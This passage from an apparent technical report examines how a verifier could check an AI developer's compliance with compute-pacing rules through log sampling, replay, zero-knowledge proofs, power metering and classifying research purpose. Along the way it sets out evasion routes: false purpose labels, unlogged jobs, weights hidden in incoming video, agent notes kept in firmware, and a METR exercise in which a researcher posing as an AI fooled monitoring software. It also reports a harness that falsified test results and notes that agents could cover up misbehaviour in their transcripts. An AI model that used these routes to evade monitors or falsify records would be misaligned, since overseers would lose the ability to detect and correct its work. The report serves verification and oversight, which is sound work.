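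A replay can also match the record when the declared computation never ran. Baker and colleagues require that a declared computation give the claimed result, and that nobody could practically have produced such a declaration without running that computation. Suppose R5 wrote a plan for a new training method and the developer wants to credit R4. The developer could declare a prompt telling R4 to copy out the plan word for word, and the replay would succeed. If a tap hashed the real prompt when it was sent, the developer cannot substitute the copying prompt later. It would have to send R4 the copying prompt at the time and run R5 somewhere the verifier cannot see, which is a problem of undeclared work.

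Baker and colleagues list further ways to spot a fake training run. In a real run, the model should improve roughly as scaling laws predict, and most of the gradients should differ from one another. Accounting for the site's compute also limits how much the developer can use to make fakes.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false. A record drawn at random is true with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* independent draws are all true with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of drawing at least one false record is therefore

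1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example of 3,200 checks when 0.1% of records are false. The chance of missing every false record is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the checks have about a 96% chance of catching the developer.

The formula does not include the total number of records. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. The invented site writes 80 million log entries a day, and a site ten times as large would also need 3,200 checks to detect a false rate of 0.1%.

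If all *k* checks pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that the false rate is below about 3/*k*. The first two columns below come from Cankaya, and the third applies them to the invented site.

| Clean checks | Highest false rate still plausible (95% confidence) | False entries a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2.4 million |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 240,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 80,000 |
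| 10,000 | 0.03% | 24,000 |

The third column shows a serious problem for Rule B, because a developer can break that rule with one job. If one of the day's 80 million entries is false, 3,200 draws have a 0.004% chance of finding it. To have a 96% chance, the verifier would have to check 96% of the entries, so the work would then grow with the size of the site.

Sampling works better against repeated cheating. If 0.01% of entries are false, one day's 3,200 checks have only a 27% chance of catching the developer, but 30 days of checks have a chance above 99.9%. That should deter a covert adversary, meaning a party willing to cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught, but it does little to deter a party that needs to cheat only once.

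The verifier is more likely to select a large job if it samples accelerator-hours instead of log entries. Job 60518 used 3,072 of the day's 2.4 million accelerator-hours, or 0.128%, so 3,200 draws would have a 98% chance of including it. The verifier could then follow the job's pointer back to agent run 7731 and the reply from R5. A one-hour experiment on eight chips would still have only about a 1% chance of being selected.

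These figures assume that a check always recognizes a false record. If it does so with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*k*. A check that misses half the false records therefore needs about twice as many draws. A check that only repeats the computation cannot detect a false purpose label, so *d* is zero and more draws do not help.

### Why the same computation gives different answers

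Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100 + 0.8 to 101.

AI chips perform billions of such additions, and the order often depends on how many requests a server is processing together. Chip type and software version also matter. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, other people's requests can affect which parts a token uses. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that word. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs,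 even though it was set to always pick the most likely word.

False alarms would quickly overwhelm an audit. If 1% of honestly recorded replies failed the comparison, 3,200 checks a day would produce 32 false alarms.

One remedy is deterministic software, which fixes the order of the additions regardless of the server's load. A verifier using the same chips and software can then demand an exact match. *EigenAI* (2026) describes such a system for commercial use. The system fixes the software versions, random seed and chip type for each request, and re-executes a result only if someone disputes it. A treaty would also need random checks, because the developer's customers would rarely have reason to dispute a result.

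Cankaya proposes recording the order of additions instead of requiring a fixed order. An emulator can use the logged settings and batch sizes to reproduce the original chip's rounding on different hardware. He has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but has not optimized the emulator for speed.

### Statistical comparison

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small rounding differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The server adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

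total = logit + temperature × noise.

The temperature sets how much the noise matters. A program generates the noise from a number called a seed, so the verifier can use the seed to reproduce the noise exactly. Any disagreement about the highest total must then come from the logits.

Suppose the verifier calculates totals of 5.40 for "model", 5.39 for "batch" and 2.10 for "piano". The recorded token's score is the gap between its total and the highest total, so "model" would score zero, "batch" 0.01 and "piano" 3.30. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01 but would not normally explain one of 3.30. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs on acceptable hardware.

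In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Using only 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model from a copy with weights rounded to four bits. Substituting R4 for R5, or the reverse, should be easy to detect because they should differ much more than two copies of one model. Checking also takes less computing time than generating, often with three to five times the throughput, because the verifier already has the whole reply and can process its tokens in parallel.

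The method worked less well when honest runs came from two types of chip. For one model, the extra variation made it hard to detect that a temperature of 1.1 had been used instead of 1.0. The seed has to be fixed in advance, because a developer that could choose it afterwards might try many seeds until one fitted the false record.

Statistical comparison is good evidence of which model ran, but because it tolerates small differences, some messages could still be hidden in the choice of words. Exact replay is much better at preventing this.

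Karvonen and colleagues also tested compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. These revealed the four-bit copy after only two tokens, but they cannot show that the model generated the text. The token comparison is safer for Rule B, because a developer could pass the fingerprint check by feeding R5's text through R4 and recording R4's internal calculations.

### Replay on the verifier's hardware

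If the verifier trusts the checking machine, the verifier can know exactly which program and weights it runs. The machine needs only enough capacity for the samples, so it can be slower than the original machine. It also handles the developer's secrets, so the developer will insist on strict limits on what it can send out.

The verifier may have no fast AI chips that it trusts. For that case, Cankaya proposes pairing a small trusted computer with a fast untrusted one. The small computer sends the model and the prompt but withholds the recorded reply, so a compromised fast machine cannot copy it. The fast machine returns its own result, and the small computer compares that result with the recorded reply.

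Long training jobs are harder to replay. Repeating all of job 60518 would take another 3,072 accelerator-hours. If the job saved its full state every six minutes, the verifier could pick one of 60 segments and repeat only that, which would take about 51 accelerator-hours. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides training into still smaller pieces. The provider commits to hashes of the intermediate results between blocks of the model's layers, and the customer later chooses which layers and training steps to repeat. That system repeats them inside a secure enclave. A rival state might not trust the enclave, but the verifier could repeat them on its own machine instead.

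Smaller segments take less work to check, but a lie about one of them is easier to miss. If the developer falsified only one of the 60 segments, checking one at random would have a 1.7% chance of finding it.

### Replay on untrusted hardware

The developer would prefer to run the replay on its own machines. The verifier would then see only hashes and outside measurements, such as how much data went in and how much computing was done. The verifier could not read the program to check whether it was training a model.

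Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the size of each computation. The developer first freezes a copy of the model and its code. The developer must then divide the site's traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs, and be able to reproduce each output by running the frozen copy on the matching input. Each input, each output and the computation between them must stay below agreed limits.

Ordinary inference fits easily within the limit. A million-token prompt takes up about two megabytes, and producing a reply uses little compute compared with training. A training run on a trillion tokens would need about a million times as much input. Splitting the run into small steps does not avoid the limit, because each step needs the current weights and other data carried over from the previous step. For a model with a trillion weights, these could take up ten terabytes or more, about five million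 times the size of the prompt.

This approach therefore suits an agreement that bans training at a site. Rule A allows some training, and job 60518 would need an exemption from the limits. The method would also let research agents through, as would any inference-only check.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted checking machine. It lets the verifier confirm, without seeing the weights, that a committed model produced a given reply. The developer generates the proof on its own chips, and the verifier checks it on an ordinary computer.

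In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that generates proofs of a model's replies, and suggested that these proofs could help verify compliance with AI pacing rules. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports Anthropic's measurements with Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Proving a reply took about 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it. One H100 chip proved about 110 tokens a second. Each proof was 18.78 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads.

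Proving every reply would be impractical at an overhead of 95 times, but the developer needs to prove only the replies that the verifier samples. Proving one token in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the computation needed for inference. FlashProve handled a batch of 24 requests in about 224 seconds, so a single H100 could prove 3,200 requests in a little over eight hours. The proofs would total about 60 gigabytes, and the verifier would need about 15 hours to check them one after another.

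Much slower systems would also use only a small share of a site's chips. Cankaya calculated that zkLLM, an earlier system that took 803 seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day on 100 chips. Those chips would be 0.05% of a site with 200,000, and the proofs could rule out a rate of false records above 0.028%. Cankaya has since written that he underestimated how soon such proofs might be practical.

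The prototype cannot yet handle most research agents, because each request is limited to 1,024 tokens. An agent's prompt, which includes its instructions and earlier results, could easily reach 100,000 tokens. If the compute needed for each proof grew only in proportion to length, 3,200 such proofs a day would need about 34 H100s. That would still be a tiny part of the invented site's capacity, although R5 might be larger than Maverick and the compute might grow faster than length.

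Rounding also causes difficulty, because proof systems compute with whole numbers while AI chips usually round fractions, so the two may give slightly different replies. Cankaya calls exact emulation of the chip's rounding inside a proof an open problem and suggests a statistical comparison in the meantime.

Until proofs can cover long prompts and training, replay on the verifier's hardware is the most useful method for an agreement like Rule A, if the developer can accept the risk to its secrets. For inference alone, proofs look more promising because neither side has to trust the other's chips.

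### Replaying an agent

An agent's run includes both computations that a verifier can repeat and events that it cannot. On 9 March, R5 may have read a website that has since changed, and its call to launch_job started a real job. Running the agent again would lead it to take different actions and might start the job a second time.

The verifier can instead check each step separately. It replays R5's reply from the stored prompt, which already contains the earlier tool results. It can also repeat some tool calls, such as the code change in the log entry, where it would apply R5's edit to the file with hash 17aa…3d and check that the result has hash b20f…84. For the website, it has to use the stored page.

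*Pollard* (2026) builds this rule into software for agents. If a step and its stored result match the record, the program returns the stored result without calling the tool. A test fails if the program makes any outside call. A match shows that nobody has changed the stored result, but not that the outside service gave a correct answer. A tap's hash could confirm that the page arrived on 9 March, but the developer might own the website that served it.

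A verifier that samples one step should also check the steps before and after it. Otherwise, R5's reply could replay perfectly even if its prompt contained a tool result that no tool returned. The stored result of each tool call should match the text in the next prompt, and the arguments of launch_job should match the scheduler's record.

Some researchers rerun the agent and check whether its tool use matches the original in meaning, even if the wording differs. They must set a threshold for how much difference to tolerate. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) identifies the choice of threshold as the limiting factor. A threshold loose enough to accept honest reruns might also accept a run that trained on a different dataset, and drawing more samples would not reveal the difference.

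## Checking that nothing was left out of the record

Replay can only test entries that exist. If the developer had never logged job 60518, no sample could include it, and every check on the other entries could still pass. Financial auditors test occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) separately from completeness (whether the records include every event). Zhao and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI agents.

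### Why a log cannot prove its own completeness

The argument compares two possible histories of the same month. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In the second, it also sends a third email that nobody approved, and the company running the agent leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, including every hash, so an auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both on whether every email was approved. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

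Signatures do not help, because the company signs the same two entries either way. Outside witnesses would expose a company that deleted the third entry after a checkpoint, but not one that never wrote it.

To support a claim, an auditor therefore needs a record that the audited party does not write and that would have shown any violation. In one hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, a signed and chained agent log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The log may be incomplete, but people also use the account, so one of them may have sent the fourth email. Checking the agent's log against the gateway's record also reveals invented entries, which appear only in the agent's log.

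### A second record of the same run

As evidence, Zhao and colleagues cite the *Hearsay* experiment, in which Dai and colleagues ran the coding harness aider in a sandbox. The sandbox kept its own ledger of every message to and from the model, every process started and every file changed. Aider falsified 28 records, and its own hash chain exposed none of them. A program exposed all 28 by comparing aider's record with the sandbox's ledger.

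That was an easy test, since Dai and colleagues had planted the falsehoods themselves. In harder tests, the program had to judge unfamiliar records one at a time:

| Test | False records caught | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider falsifies its record as it runs | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Altered records from a second model's runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Altered records from a third model's runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

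The single false alarm in the second test makes the program look more accurate than it is, because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exemptions after reading the records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the program flagged 37 clean records. The third test avoids this problem. In a separate test without the ledger, a panel of people noticed 37% of altered records.

Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. After a one-line repair, all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

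The ledger needs to cover actions as well as messages. In another experiment, the harness changed failed software test results to passes before showing them to the model, so the false results also entered the ledger's copy of the conversation. The ledger had separately logged each test process's exit code, which exposed all 11 false results.

These results assume that an honest party runs the sandbox. To check that party, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. At the invented site, however, the developer writes the harness, runs the servers and provides the model, so it controls all three records. A verifier would need its own second record, for example from a network tap. Even then, the verifier would have nothing to compare for an agent on a machine with no tap.

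### Balancing the accelerator-hours

Any unrecorded job still occupies chips. A verifier that knows how many chips the site has can therefore look for missing time:

unexplained hours = chips × hours − logged accelerator-hours − verified idle accelerator-hours.

An invented day at the site might look like this:

| Use | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Research agents | 480,000 |
| Serving customers | 1,080,000 |
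| Other logged jobs | 528,000 |
| Verified idle time | 168,000 |
| Unexplained | 144,000 |
| Installed capacity (100,000 × 24) | 2,400,000 |

The unexplained hours are 6% of the total, equal to 6,000 accelerators running all day without a record.

The idle time needs as much scrutiny as the gap. Dean and Larsen count chips as idle if they are switched off or not in use, such as spares kept to replace failed chips, machines that are down, and new racks that have not started work. Idle time is 7% of compute in their example, and the table uses the same share. If the verifier accepted the developer's estimate without checking it, up to 7,000 accelerators could run secret work while the log listed them as idle.

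A developer could also make the figures balance falsely. It could leave out job 60518 and add 3,072 accelerator-hours to customer service. It could log a job as taking six hours when it took four, and use the chips for something else in the other two. Replay can help with both by checking that the declared work is real and measuring how long it takes on the same type of chip. The balance also assumes a correct chip count. If the developer hid 6,000 chips from the inspectors and left their work out of the log, the figures would still balance.

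As Lifland notes, an auditor must rule out hidden uses of compute as well as check the declared ones. The balance helps rule out hidden uses, but only inside the declared site. It also cannot detect capabilities research labeled as safety research, because the hours add up whatever the label. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about outside compute and mislabeling because both can happen without anyone intending to deceive. They want companies to state explicitly that they neither use outside compute nor mislabel research, in disclosures that carry penalties for misreporting.

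### What a 6% error would permit

Dean and Larsen expect the error in a company's disclosure to stay within about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure, but this is an estimate for a system that nobody has deployed. If the 6% is a share of all compute, it corresponds to the 144,000 accelerator-hours in the table.

Rule A limits capabilities research to 20% of the site's compute, or 480,000 accelerator-hours. A developer that logged exactly that much could really be using 624,000 hours, which is 26% of the site's compute and 30% more than the rule allows. The verifier could instead count all unexplained hours against the developer, but an honest developer would then have to keep its logged capabilities research to 336,000 hours, or 14% of the site's compute.

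The same error matters more when the limit is stricter. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research uses 64% of compute, so a tenfold cut would leave it with 6.4%. If another 6% were hidden, the true share would be 12.4%, and the cut would be only about fivefold.

A 6% gap gives almost no assurance about Rule B, because 46 jobs the size of job 60518 could fit in it every day. If R5 ran on the 6,000 unrecorded accelerators at the same speed as the site's other agents, it would produce about 518 billion tokens a day.

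The gap would be less useful for secretly training a very large model. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak, 6,000 of them would take about 16 months to reach 10^26 operations, the level above which a US executive order temporarily required reports on training runs. Small experiments are the greater concern, since many algorithmic innovations need less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, and the gap is large enough for 750 clusters of that size.

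A 6% limit could therefore be enough for an agreement that only aims to slow a developer down substantially, but not for one that bans particular experiments.

### Counting chips and metering power

Outside estimates of a company's chip count are too rough to use here. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026), a Russian report on an investigation by The Guardian, puts the number of AI accelerators Microsoft had deployed at 2.2 million, based on internal documents. Experts had forecast twice as many. An error that large would hide a 6% gap, so inspectors would have to count chips on site and update the count as new ones arrive.

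A verifier could use its own power meters to check whether the chips are busy, but the energy a chip uses for each operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on one Nvidia A100 chip. Most of the difference came from number format, since 32-bit arithmetic takes far more energy than 8-bit. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on which numbers the chip multiplied.

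A developer could exploit this range. It could do its declared work at 1.10 picojoules per operation when the verifier has to allow for 2.19, and spend the difference on hidden 8-bit work costing as little as 0.51. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. With these measurements, the most hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of the chip's 16-bit capacity, is the smaller of

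2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*).

The first limit comes from energy. It rises with *h* because more declared work can hide more undeclared work, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second limit comes from time, since undeclared work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The factor of 2 appears because the A100 can do 8-bit work twice as fast as 16-bit work.

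The two limits meet at 1.16 when *h* is 0.42. A power meter alone therefore cannot rule out hidden work larger than the chip's 16-bit capacity. This bound rests on assumptions that favor the cheat. For example, the 0.51 figure comes from multiplying zeros, and useful work would draw more power. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41.

The bound falls to 0.059 in their most restrictive case, in which the verifier can also rerun the declared work under observed operating conditions. At the invented site, that would be about 5,900 accelerators' worth of work. The 0.059 figure happens to be close to Dean and Larsen's 6%, but one limits hidden operations and the other limits errors in a disclosure. Power metering looks useful when combined with replay but weak on its own.

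The formula also suggests that the agreement should require the developer to switch idle chips off completely. At *h* = 0, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 26% of a chip's capacity, because the chip might be computing while its power draw still looks idle. For 7,000 idle accelerators, that equals the full capacity of about 1,800. If idle chips had to be off, the meter would only need to show that they drew no power.

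A meter for the whole site could instead detect the regular rhythm that training steps produce in power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, tests a program that tracks this rhythm as its frequency drifts. In simulated power traces, the program detected training hidden in workloads declared as inference. The simulated sites had one dominant workload and a background of smaller training jobs. Job 60518 would probably look like part of that background.

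### Recognizing declared work from a chip's current

In an experiment published in November 2026, Kimpson put a sensor much closer to the computation. He clamped a current probe around the auxiliary power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Some of the training was disguised, for example by alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference as a second program, or making its timing irregular.

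He then fitted a detector using only recordings of permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating replies). He set the alarm threshold using separate recordings of permitted work. The detector scored each five-second stretch of current by how much it differed from permitted work. It needed no examples of model training, so the verifier did not have to guess how a developer might cheat.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including disguised training. Kimpson also ran it continuously on a day when inference alternated with 188 usable episodes of hidden training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, although an alarm was already sounding when 47 of them began.

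There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Most of that time was idle, and less than half an hour was inference. Because the inference sample was so short, the true rate during inference could be as high as about six false alarms an hour.

The detector depends on complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of both the recordings used to fit the detector and those used to set its threshold, the alarm sounded for 99.97% of idle time, which a verifier would notice immediately. When he fitted the detector only to recordings of reply generation but included idling in the recordings that set the threshold, the threshold rose so high that the detector missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

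A verifier can test for this by running known training and checking that the detector flags it. The silent detector would fail this test, since it flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. A dishonest developer might still pass by training secretly while the verifier records the permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training, in 18 stretches, to the threshold recordings completely hid one kind of disguised training. The detector still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training would have missed the problem. Kimpson concludes that the verifier must control the recording sessions and test the detector with training that closely resembles permitted work.

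### From one chip to a whole site

Kimpson used a small model with 168 million weights, and the disguises did not adapt to his detector. He did not test one probe on several chips. If every accelerator at the invented site had its own probe, and each probe gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 alarms an hour. The developer would also serve many models under varying loads, and the verifier would need recordings of all of them. Recordings from one day may not be enough, because in one check a detector fitted to about four minutes of a single session flagged 29% of honest inference from other days.

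Because Rule A permits some training, the recordings of permitted work would have to include training, which could also hide forbidden training. Kimpson's detector stopped flagging full fine-tuning, which is further training of all of a model's weights, when training made up 7% of the recordings used to fit it. The method is therefore better suited to a site that permits only inference. Even there, an unlogged research agent running R5 might look just like R5 answering a customer.

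An alarm would also need investigation before anyone could treat it as a violation, because it means only that the chip did something unlike the recorded work. The detector raised alarms on undeclared work unrelated to AI, and on training runs that threw away every update and so produced no model.

### Wiping the memory

A verifier could also disrupt unrecorded work by periodically wiping every server's memory. A hidden training run would then have to reload its weights and other data over the network, where a tap could record the transfer.

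The verifier needs proof that the server erased its memory. It could send enough random data to fill the memory, then ask for a hash of all that data combined with a new random number. A server that had kept 10 gigabytes of secret data would not have room for the last 10 gigabytes of random data, so it could not compute the right hash. A short deadline would stop it from fetching the missing data from another machine.

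Suppose a server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus 2,000 gigabytes of main memory. Filling all 2,640 gigabytes over a 400-gigabit link would take about 53 seconds. Wiping the server this way every ten minutes would take up about 9% of its time, not counting the time to reload the permitted model. The verifier would also need to wipe any disks in the server, or the developer could keep the secret data there.

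Even if the verifier checks everything it sees leaving the server, wiping provides a second line of defense in case the developer uses spare compute for secret work and sends out the results through a channel the verifier has missed. Wiping also requires limits on incoming traffic. If a site receives large amounts of video for its agents, for example, the developer could hide a model's weights in the video and restore them after each wipe.

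Hidden agents would be much harder to disrupt than hidden training. The server would reload R5 after every wipe because R5 is a permitted model. The agent would need to save only its notes, and a few thousand bytes of notes could fit in a firmware chip that the verifier had not wiped.

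## What a record can show about the purpose of research

Suppose that the log includes every job at the invented site, every entry is accurate, and the verifier has confirmed both. The verifier then knows that R5 ran train.py on 512 accelerators for six hours. But the "safety research" label in the purpose field for job 60518 is only what the developer or its agent chose to write there. Whether the job broke Rule B depends on whether that label is right.

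### Action, stated reason, effect and intent

Readers of a record can easily confuse four things: what the agent did, the reason someone gave for it, the likely effect of the work, and the intent behind it.

| | For job 60518 | What a complete and accurate log can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Action | R5 started a training job | What happened, when, and on how many chips |
| Stated reason | Safety research, project P-118 | Who gave the reason and when, but not whether it is true |
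| Likely effect | The result might make later models more capable | Nothing by itself, though experts can use it to make a forecast |
| Intent | What the developer wanted from the job | Nothing by itself, though it may contain circumstantial evidence |

In the hypothetical case of the unapproved email, an auditor can reach a verdict without knowing anyone's intent. The agent's chat interface had logged a confirmation under one user's account. Zhao and colleagues say that even if every record survives, an auditor cannot determine what the user understood or meant by it. The auditor can still conclude that the email violated the policy, which required an approval from the authorization server, because there was none.

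With research agents, it is not even clear whose intent matters. R5 launched the job, another agent delegated the task, and an employee presumably approved the project, perhaps each for a different reason. Dean and Larsen avoid the problem by defining capabilities work by its effects, counting any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Under that definition, a developer could not exempt job 60518 by proving good intentions.

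Effects are also hard to judge, even with very good access. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations still had significant uncertainty. METR was estimating how much AI speeds up research across the whole company, and isolating the effect of one six-hour job would probably be harder.

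### From a transcript to a purpose

An auditor who reads the transcript of run 7731 and concludes that job 60518 was safety research relies on four premises:

1. The transcript reflects the work.
2. The work has one main use.
3. The reviewer, whether a person or an AI classifier, recognizes that use.
4. Nobody puts the result to another use later.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold, and none of the failures requires anyone to lie.

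### Whether the transcript reflects the work

Research agents write down more of their thinking than people do, and companies have already let outsiders read some of it. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

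A test at Anthropic suggests that such reasoning is valuable evidence. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing an AI model trying to escape monitoring. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR infers that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

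Written reasoning can also mislead, and METR has tested how misleading it can be. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in agents' reasoning and logs, but wants companies to treat the transcripts of a potentially hostile agent as untrusted.

This evidence concerns agents that act against their developer's wishes. So does the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways people can no longer stop or correct. METR lists among its main publications a proposal for keeping the public better informed about this risk. Knowing more about the risk could help a government decide whether it wants Rule B. A breach of Rule B is different, because the developer may have asked for the research that R5 did. R5 would then have nothing to hide from its developer, and a monitor that looks for disobedience would have no reason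 to raise an alarm.

An accurate transcript can still give the wrong impression, because an agent knows only what somebody has told it. Suppose an employee asks R5 to find out which training data make a model more likely to refuse dangerous requests. R5 reasons sincerely about safety throughout. The employee also wants to use the filtering method for R6, the next model, because it also removes low-quality data. The transcript accurately records R5's reasoning but contains nothing about R6.

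An auditor might learn more from project plans, budgets and conversations with staff. METR may now be able to do this at Anthropic, which has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Such access could work well within one country, but a rival state is unlikely to get it. There will also be fewer plans and conversations to examine as agents take over more of the work.

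Transcripts would also lose much of their value if models stopped reasoning in words. Lifland mentions a ban on "neuralese", reasoning in strings of numbers that people cannot read, as a possible safeguard. If R5 reasoned in neuralese, the auditor would not know why it launched the job even if the developer handed over its complete reasoning.

### Whether the work has one main use

Suppose job 60518 tested a new routine for multiplying matrices on the site's chips, which makes every model run 25% faster. The developer installs it everywhere. Customer requests that took 1,080,000 accelerator-hours a day now take 864,000. The research agents also run 25% faster, so in their 480,000 hours they do work that used to take 600,000.

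The developer could truthfully call this product development, because customers get more than twice as many of the affected hours as research does. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, it is capabilities work because it improves capabilities, whatever else it does. The broad definition seems right here, since exempting mainly commercial work would let a developer make its research more efficient without limit, as long as it served enough customers.

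The label makes little difference under Rule A, however. Counting the job as capabilities research adds 3,072 hours to the day's total, or 0.64% of the allowance. The total does not reflect the 25% gain, because Rule A limits the hours the developer uses, not what it gets out of each hour. A cap on hours can still slow such discoveries if finding one good routine takes hundreds of failed experiments, since the hours spent on those count too.

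Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, openly accept this limitation. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible, so how a reviewer classifies them matters little. This approach is reasonable for a cap on total compute but poorly suited to Rule B, under which one small job is a breach. Even for a cap, it looks risky if many important algorithmic innovations need fewer than eight chips.

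### Whether a reviewer can recognize the use

Dean and Larsen would have AI classifiers and people sort the logged workloads together. Their capabilities category centrally includes

- experiments to improve algorithms and data;
- generating or filtering data;
- training more capable models;
- internal inference in support of any of these.

They concede that a precise definition is hard to give, and they have little confidence in any single detail of the proposal. They also argue that the exact wording is not very important, as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from compute it has classified as something else.

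Westover and Sheffield set three tests for a definition. Restricting what it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The restriction should still do so if companies adjust or reframe their work to avoid the label. Reasonable experts should largely agree on how the definition classifies an activity, even when they disagree about how useful that activity is for capabilities.

Classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would pass all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute for safety and allows outside access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. If reviewers struggle with the narrower definition, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, the one for narrow product development, or both. Because the boundaries are fuzzy,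 they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI.

This preference has a drawback, as an example shows. Of the site's 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day, 1,008,000 go to research agents and other logged jobs. Suppose reviewers classify these hours, of which 480,000 are actually capabilities research and 528,000 are not. The error rates below are invented.

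| Share of capabilities hours missed | Share of other hours wrongly counted | Reviewers' total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 482,400 |
| 1% | 15% | 554,400 |

In the first row, the two kinds of error almost cancel out. In the second row, reviewers lean the way Westover and Sheffield recommend, and a developer exactly at the limit appears to be 15% over it. To appear within the limit, an honest developer would have to keep its real capabilities research to about 391,000 hours, or 16% of the site's compute instead of 20%.

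Errors add up under Rule B. Suppose R5 carries out 10,000 permitted tasks and one forbidden task in its first 14 days. Reviewers with the error rates in the first row would have a 95% chance of flagging the forbidden task, but would also flag about 500 permitted ones. Someone would have to investigate all the flagged tasks to find the breach.

Whether either rule works therefore depends on the real error rates. The 6% in Dean and Larsen's proposal can't be used in their place, because it is a limit they argue for and not a measurement. One way to measure accuracy would be to have two panels of experts independently classify the same few hundred real projects. If the panels often disagreed, no classifier could satisfy both, and the definition would fail Westover and Sheffield's third test.

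Some of the material for such a test may already exist. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how Anthropic allocates its compute, so Anthropic has had to sort its workloads. It plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures. The evaluators could label a sample of workloads before seeing the company's labels, then publish how often the two sets of labels matched.

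AI review might work poorly for Rule B in particular, because the rule applies to a developer's newest model. The verifier's classifier would probably run on an older or weaker model than R5, at least during the first 14 days, and might be unable to interpret R5's most advanced work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts to study how much AI speeds up research, which is a different task from identifying the research's purpose.

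### A project split among many agents

A reviewer may also fail to identify a project's purpose because no single transcript contains enough of the project. Suppose run 7702 is developing a better way to train models and divides the work among five agents. One cleans a dataset, another writes a test for arithmetic errors, and two compare settings for a small model. The fifth agent, run 7731, launches job 60518. Read separately, the first four transcripts could belong to almost any project at the site, including safety research. This can happen even if nobody is hiding anything, because such agents normally divide up tasks.

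The reviewer should therefore classify the whole project and apply the verdict to every run in it. This requires a record of which agent started which, like the field in R5's log entry that names run 7702. The pointers in Dean and Larsen's format connect agents to the jobs they launch, but don't always show when one agent delegates to another.

Agents can also cooperate without one starting the other. For example, one agent may save a file that another opens a week later. To find this connection, the auditor needs the hashes of the files each job read and wrote. If the dataset that job 60518 used has the same hash as the file the first agent saved, the auditor can link the two runs.

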